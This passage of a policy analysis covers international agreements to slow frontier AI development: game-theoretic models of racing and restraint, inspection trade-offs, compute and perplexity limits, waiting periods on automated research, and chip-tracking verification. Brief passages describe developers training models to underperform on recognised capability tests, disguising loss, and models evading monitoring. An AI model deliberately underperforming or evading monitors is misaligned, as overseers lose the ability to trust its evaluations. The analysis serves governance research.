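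That last step depends on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that the cost falls on everyone as soon as one country accelerates, so a country that holds back alone prevents nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the danger depends on how careful the winner is, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. A state that holds back might still win, and would then win safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. Below a ratio of about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each holds back whatever the other does. If the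 loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is far ahead, it may hold back while the laggard takes risks to overtake it.

The result from Roussel and colleagues is more encouraging, although it applies better to a slowdown than to a pause. When both states in their model "pause", one of them still develops superintelligence, but with full precautions. They also argue that governments' estimates of the danger have been rising since 2023, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. Those are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought victory was a year away.

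*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so the prisoner's dilemma is more or less assumed. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the danger.

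In the example with A = 10 and B = 2, sharing benefits equally through a consortium would not raise the expected payoff from restraint. Each state would receive 6, which is already the average payoff from restraint, so sharing would only remove the gamble. It would make cheating less attractive only if it continued after a cheater had won, but a state that had just broken the treaty would have little reason to keep its promise to share.

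### How long cheating can go unpunished

States deal with each other repeatedly, so others may later punish a state that cheats today. The threat of punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if punishment comes soon enough.

Let T be the payoff per period for cheating while others comply, R the payoff for mutual restraint, and P the payoff for mutual racing. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. A state that always complies gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T for L periods, until the others have noticed and responded, and P from then on because everyone races. Its total is

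[T(1 − d^L) + P d^L] / (1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P d^L, which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the first table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4 = 0.5. Let each period be a quarter of a year and d = 0.9. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, complying is worth more than cheating when the lag is six quarters, but not when it is seven. Compliance is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-quarter lag and 30.9 with a seven-quarter lag.

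If T is 20, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, or 0.895. Restraint then survives a lag of at most one quarter, because 0.9 exceeds 0.895 and 0.81 does not. If detection and response together took eight months, an agreement would hold with T = 5 but fail with T = 20. T would be high if governments believed that a small lead in automated AI research would quickly grow into a large one. An agreement would therefore be most fragile when people most wanted it, because this belief is also the main reason for wanting a slowdown.

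The same formula shows what a consortium could change.

| Change to the agreement | T | R | P | Longest lag restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 quarters |
| Larger benefits for compliance | 5 | 4 | 1 | 13 quarters |
| Cheaters lose access to benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 quarters |
| Cheaters keep a head start | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 quarters |
| Very large prize for cheating | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 quarter |
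| Very large prize, larger benefits | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 quarter |

Shared benefits raise R, and the threat of withdrawing them lowers P. Both make a large difference when the prize for cheating is moderate. When the prize is very large, adding 1 to R has no effect, and R would have to rise from 3 to almost 10 for restraint to hold despite a six-quarter lag. The fourth row shows a risk particular to AI. The basic calculation assumes that the race is even again once others respond, but a state that trained a better model in secret still has the model and can use it to do more research.

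### When the winner can end the game

The calculation also assumes that there is always a later period in which to punish. A Lawfare essay that criticises the AI race describes the fear behind it, which is that winning may bring absolute military dominance and coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. If a cheater can reach dominance before anyone responds, it is never punished. If it then gets 5 in every period for ever, cheating is worth 50 at d = 0.9, compared with 30 for compliance. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here it makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state puts more value on permanent victory.

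Abraham and colleagues study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, ending the game. Until then, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable when the expected gain from accelerating, multiplied by (1 − p)/p, is smaller than the extra ordinary return that restraint brings. In the earlier example, with a cost of 1, the gain from accelerating is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, the extra return must exceed only about 0.07 per round. If the chance is 50%, it must exceed 1.4. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches. Restraint also may not bring higher returns in the meantime, since companies earn money from better models. A consortium could help by giving compliant members benefits that a cheater would not get.

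An agreement can weaken even if neither side's AI improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as it closes the gap with the paused leader, so a follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need twelve months to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating after one year would therefore need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7 months.

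The two countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before that cost, successful cheating 3.2, and a race 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which also rules out an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

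These dates come from a made-up scenario, and small changes in the inputs shift them considerably. But the mechanism seems sound, and it suggests that a pause should limit new chips as well as training. A 32% chance of discovery is also a poor standard for a danger of this kind. It would deter a government that calculated correctly, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

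The usual punishment for cheating is to resume the race, but Gan points out that this threat becomes less believable the more dangerous a race is. In Gan's simulation, where an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than retaliate, and a follower that understood this could cheat freely. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. An agreement among governments that really fear AI would therefore need punishments other than racing.

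*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would increase its chance of winning. In an exclusive consortium, a member with few chips and no frontier researchers of its own would gain little by defecting, but the country that hosts the laboratory could gain a lot by seizing it.

### Teams, enmity and information

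A consortium would reduce the number of competitors and give them a stake in the same project. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of what this might achieve. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

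Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

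Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

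In this model, more enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

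The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, as the lower half of the table shows.

The lessons about the number of teams and enmity favour a consortium, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams into joint projects. More recent work supports the lesson about numbers. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the same resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Shared ownership should reduce enmity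 too, but it does nothing about a secret team outside the consortium.

The result about information probably isn't an argument against inspections, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. They can use information only to decide whether to gamble. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

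When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the risk is constant once the firms are ahead of safety research, the intermediate region runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so favours restraint.

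Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models for a while. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough because, as in the repeated game above, a longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead. Information therefore supports restraint when the parties have an agreement and can respond to a violation. Without an agreement, they may only learn how close the race is.

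AI companies count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else, so, left to themselves, they would slow down less often than the public would want. A government can correct this with penalties that reduce a company's gain from cheating, but no one can impose similar penalties on a powerful government. An exclusive consortium might control the companies within its member states fairly well but do little to change competition between those states.

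### Why stable coalitions are often small

Most of the models so far have two players. With more, each state may prefer to stay out while others slow down. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. According to Gan's summary of his 2003 book, such treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their terms make it in each country's own interest to join and comply. Research of this kind often finds that only small coalitions are stable, and a simple example shows why.

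Suppose there are 100 countries, and each one that slows its AI development loses 2.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country will slow down alone, because it would end up 1.5 worse off. If three slow down together, each gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would each be 0.5 worse off by continuing, so they would stop too, and the one that left would lose its gain. All three therefore stay. A fourth country would gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining but 3 by staying out, so the coalition stays at three, although each country would gain 97.5 if all 100 took part.

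Large coalitions are stable in this model mainly when there is little to gain from them. The stable size is the smallest whole number that is at least the cost divided by the benefit. If the benefit were only 0.03, the stable coalition would have 84 members, but full cooperation would be worth just 0.5 to each country.

Unlike a pollution agreement, a slowdown of frontier AI needs only a handful of countries to join, because most countries cannot train frontier models. The rest do little harm by staying out, as long as nobody moves chips to them. However, a single holdout matters more than it does with pollution, because one capable country outside the agreement could undo most of the benefit. This gives each capable country a reason to stay in, since it knows the agreement would collapse without it. The situation resembles a stag hunt with several hunters, where the need for trust grows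 with the number of hunters. If each of the others is 90% likely to comply, independently of the rest, a state with one partner faces a 10% chance of betrayal, and a state with four partners faces a 34% chance that at least one will betray it.

Benefits reserved for members can enlarge a coalition. In the example, a members-only benefit of more than 1.5 would make joining better than staying out, however many had already joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had a similar effect by restricting trade with outsiders. A consortium could offer members access to its models, as several of the proposals do, and most countries would probably find this attractive. But access is unlikely to be enough for a country that believes it could win the race alone, because it would compare membership with everything it might gain from winning.

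### What inspection gives away

Much of the difficulty of maintaining a slowdown would disappear if violations were visible at once. States could make violations easier to see by letting inspectors in everywhere, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is the other information inspectors would gain. An inspection that shows a base contains no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base.

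In this model, one state might secretly arm, and another decides whether to accept a deal. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterrence requires a 70% chance of catching a violation, and the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on the assumption that access can make detection as reliable as necessary, which may not be true for a small, easily hidden activity such as AI research.

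Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies and newspapers could easily follow battleship construction. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch from civilian to military production, so only intrusive inspections would have worked. Britain feared that such inspections would reveal the weakness of its defences, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

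In a more extreme case, weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, though Iraq no longer had any.

In the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections, but mobile missiles were harder to limit. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators found a narrower method. Inspectors would have access to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the forbidden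 type without revealing details of other missiles.

AI resembles aircraft more than battleships, because the same chips have both permitted and forbidden uses. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might also learn a company's methods or military plans. The equivalent of the missile sensor would be a device that reported only whether a training run broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and they have reason to doubt it because the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

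According to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. This suggests that a deal on AI might become possible quite suddenly, so it would help to have inspection methods ready.

Sharing benefits does not reduce the danger that inspections will expose secrets, since a state that receives cheap medicines from a consortium still has military secrets in its data centres. If members had actually moved all their frontier research into a joint laboratory, inspectors would find fewer commercial secrets at home. But a consortium that sent out its own inspectors would be a poor neutral monitor, because its researchers could use whatever the inspectors learned. An inspectorate with no laboratory would have less use for a stolen method, though it would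 still have to keep out its members' spies.

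## Defining the training and research to be restricted

If inspectors are to report only whether a laboratory broke the rules, the rules must leave little to judgement. Governments could restrict certain kinds of research, training that uses more than a set amount of compute, models above a measured level of capability, or the speed at which AI systems help to build their successors.

| Basis of the rule | What to count | Who can count it | Main weakness |
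|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in a training run | The developer, the data centre's owner, or inspectors who know the chips and the running time | Better methods need fewer operations |
| Kind of research | Subject and purpose of the work | A committee that reads proposals and papers | Harmless and dangerous work overlap |
| Measured capability | Scores on tests | Anyone with access to the model | Most results come after training, and developers can influence them |
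| Speed of automated research | Waiting time, or the rate of improvement | People inside the company | Research continues with older models |

### Training compute

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each one performs per second, times the length of the run. The developer knows this figure and the owner of the data centre can estimate it closely, but anyone else must find the chips before they can estimate it.

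The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make training runs above 10^24 FLOP illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training by slowing down any group that tries to break the ban with a hidden cluster. The largest cluster a group could legally hide is sixteen H100s, each of which performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. Running at half that speed, the cluster would perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second, and would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years.

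An agreement would also have to specify which operations count toward a limit. Chips can usually perform about twice as many operations per second when they store each number in half as many bits, so the same hardware can produce quite different totals. Developers can also split training into stages, or use one model to write training data for another. A limit on training does not cover the compute people use to run a finished model, although some models give better answers when they run for longer.

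Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), but people could keep using existing models. MAGIC has the same 10^24 FLOP limit, while Forethought's is a thousand times higher.

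All of these limits weaken as algorithmic efficiency improves. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates a factor of about six. The table applies both rates to a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Compute needed, threefold gains | Compute needed, sixfold gains |
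|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to train a model with the capability falls below the 10^24 FLOP limit after about 15 months and below 10^22 FLOP after a little under four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train such a model in about two weeks without asking permission. At the threefold rate, these drops take just over two years and just over six years, respectively.

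Governments could keep lowering the limit. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^22 within two years, and it would then forbid much small-scale work.

A higher limit may already be out of date. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models, which used less than a tenth of Forethought's 10^27 limit. The biggest companies could also complete a 10^26 FLOP training run quickly. A site with half a million H100s running at half speed could finish it in under five days.

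*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of those models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods developers found in 2026 made training three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP. That is a guess about one company's models, but it is a fair point that frontier training still needs far more compute than a small group could hide. The MIRI limit would probably cover all these models today. If one of them takes 10^26 FLOP, sixfold yearly gains would bring it below 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half years.

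### Research into better methods

The MIRI draft tries to slow this erosion by restricting the research that causes it. It would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include a method for training large models on thousands of scattered home computers. The ban would begin with certain work in machine learning and could extend to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. It would exempt AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Developers with permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and inspectors would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research.

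Even an imperfectly enforced ban could be worth having. If it held efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, the compute needed for a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would take 5.7 years to fall below 10^24 FLOP, instead of 15 months at the sixfold rate.

Deciding which research to ban is harder than counting the operations used in a training run, because someone has to judge where the research will lead. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, chiefly as a better way to translate text. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A ban that exempted particular applications, such as translation, might well have allowed this research.

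Ideas are also difficult to contain. A researcher can test many of them on a few chips, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it in a large one takes more compute, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher and colleagues also note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

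The small number of researchers is less reassuring now that AI systems do much of the work. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so a few researchers could use many copies of one to develop better methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors. Their framework concentrates on training because they hoped to stop before such a model existed. A government adopting it at the end of 2026 would have to determine whether it could still stop before that point.

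Another proposal, known as Plan A, takes the opposite approach to ideas. As backslashN describes it, researchers could safely publish advances in algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nobody would have to police what researchers thought about. But every published advance would make smaller clusters useful to anyone breaking the pause. If frontier models already need less compute than people assumed, governments would have to monitor small clusters sooner or shorten the pause.

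If an exclusive consortium's scientists kept looking for better methods during a pause, each method that leaked would reduce the compute an outsider needed. The consortium would have to stop much of its own research as well as its training, or guard the results extremely well.

Restrictions this broad would hinder much harmless work. A university training a weather model with 10^23 FLOP would need permission and could use only approved methods. A hospital running existing models on 17 H100s would have to move them into a monitored facility. Methods that make training cheaper also help scientists and small companies, so a ban on finding them would raise costs for people with no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the harm outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions might have to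 be fairly broad within AI.

Governments could probably stop large companies from funding and publishing forbidden research, but they could not stop a capable person from trying an idea on a small computer. A research ban is therefore more likely to delay than to prevent discoveries that make a compute threshold less effective.

### Measured capability

A capability limit would apply to what a model can do rather than how much training it took, so it would not need lowering whenever methods improved. The developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the model, would test the model and compare its scores with a ceiling.

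By then, though, the model usually exists, and Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous one. Testing at intervals during training would help, but an evaluator might still miss an ability nobody had thought to test for.

Tests also become less useful for setting limits as models approach the highest achievable score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. A limit of 95% would therefore never have stopped any developer, while a limit of 90% would have stopped GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4o, which scored only 1.5 points lower, at 88.7%.

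Developers normally want high test scores, but a ceiling on them would make developers want low ones. They could then train a model to do badly on tests they recognised. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that such rules depend on accurate evaluations, and argues that evaluations are not on track to fill the role people expect of them.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure based on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text and does not depend on exam questions. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

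Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its fourth root is about 0.354. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that root, or about 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

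Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large dataset, and that perplexity is therefore a good basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the expected range is around 2. Enforcing a perplexity limit would therefore require measuring fairly small differences.

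Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood their models and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, and neither did Altman and Brockman when they supported the idea a week later. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

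A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because a developer that finds a more efficient training method reaches it with fewer operations. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop a run at the limit. An inspector could measure it too, given access to the raw model and a suitable secret text. But perplexity does not show which abilities a model has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity level.

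Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply, gives the details.

The first is that perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz makes a similar point. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed most of the company's progress in that time.

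Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat while giving up almost nothing, for example by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time at the limit to find better ways of training.

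In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity might allow. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity before reinforcement learning improved 52% as fast as the best models of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, so the limit could slow progress even less.

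Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's model divides a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 2.1, while company B's divides it into 80 and has a perplexity of 2.5. B predicts the passage slightly better despite its higher perplexity, because its total loss over the passage is 80 × ln 2.5 = 73.3, while A's is 100 × ln 2.1 = 74.2. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction that puts models on a common number of tokens. This would account for the different tokens, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

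A lower perplexity does not even guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. For example, if a model gives the right answer to each of two yes-or-no questions a probability of 0.6, it gets both right and has a perplexity of 1.67. A model that gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45 gets the second question wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.50 because the first probability is so high.

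Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems sensible for companies that want to share information. But if an exclusive consortium legally defined its ban by perplexity alone, too much frontier research would remain outside it.

### A speed limit on automated research

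Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the wait "a control rod" for the automation of AI research, a reference to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

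Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may extend later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, the company can still use a new model for safety and security work (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). Amodei considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

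The delay would probably be modest. Gould and Bostock put the waiting period into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the one being held back. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not add the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each wait added its full 14 days, the total would be 84 days.

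Governments could instead limit the rate of improvement directly, but they would need a reliable way to measure it. The Straits Times reported that the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Other indicators are much less dependable. Anthropic calls lines of code a poor proxy for output and says its figure of an eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. A company could also make its progress look slower by withholding its best model from the tests.

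Counting days is simpler, but the rule would still need careful definitions. A company might improve its models in small steps, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last, or use an unfinished version before training officially ended. It might describe research as safety work when the results also made models more capable. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's records could catch some of this, but an inspector outside the building couldn't tell whether the company was observing the wait, because the same chips would be running either way.

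## Detecting forbidden training and research

To detect forbidden work, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are used for, and what the people able to build frontier AI are working on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, surveys the possible methods. It assumes a difficult case, in which the violator is a government with billions of dollars to spend and full control of its own buildings. The table gives the paper's estimates of how much development each method still needs.

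| Method | What it can show | Development needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Under 1 year |
| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are still in place | Usable now, given access |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their power supply | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between chips | That a group of chips cannot join a large training run | Under 1 year |
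| Power and network readings, compared with approved work | Whether chips have changed task | Under 2 years |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Recomputing declared work | Whether a training run happened as described | 1–5 years |
| Secure devices attached to chips | What the chips are doing, with the option of stopping them | 2–5 years |

Detection methods that need little development usually require extensive access. An inspector who can read all the code on site needs hardly any new technology, whereas a sealed device that reports only rule-breaking would take years to build. These estimates date from November 2024, but a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on devices built into chips and still expected good ones to take two to five years.

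### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count when they are new. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of that market, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. The MIRI draft would halt AI chip production at any factory where inspectors could not do this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips because such factories are too large and complex. But China has its own growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access there too.

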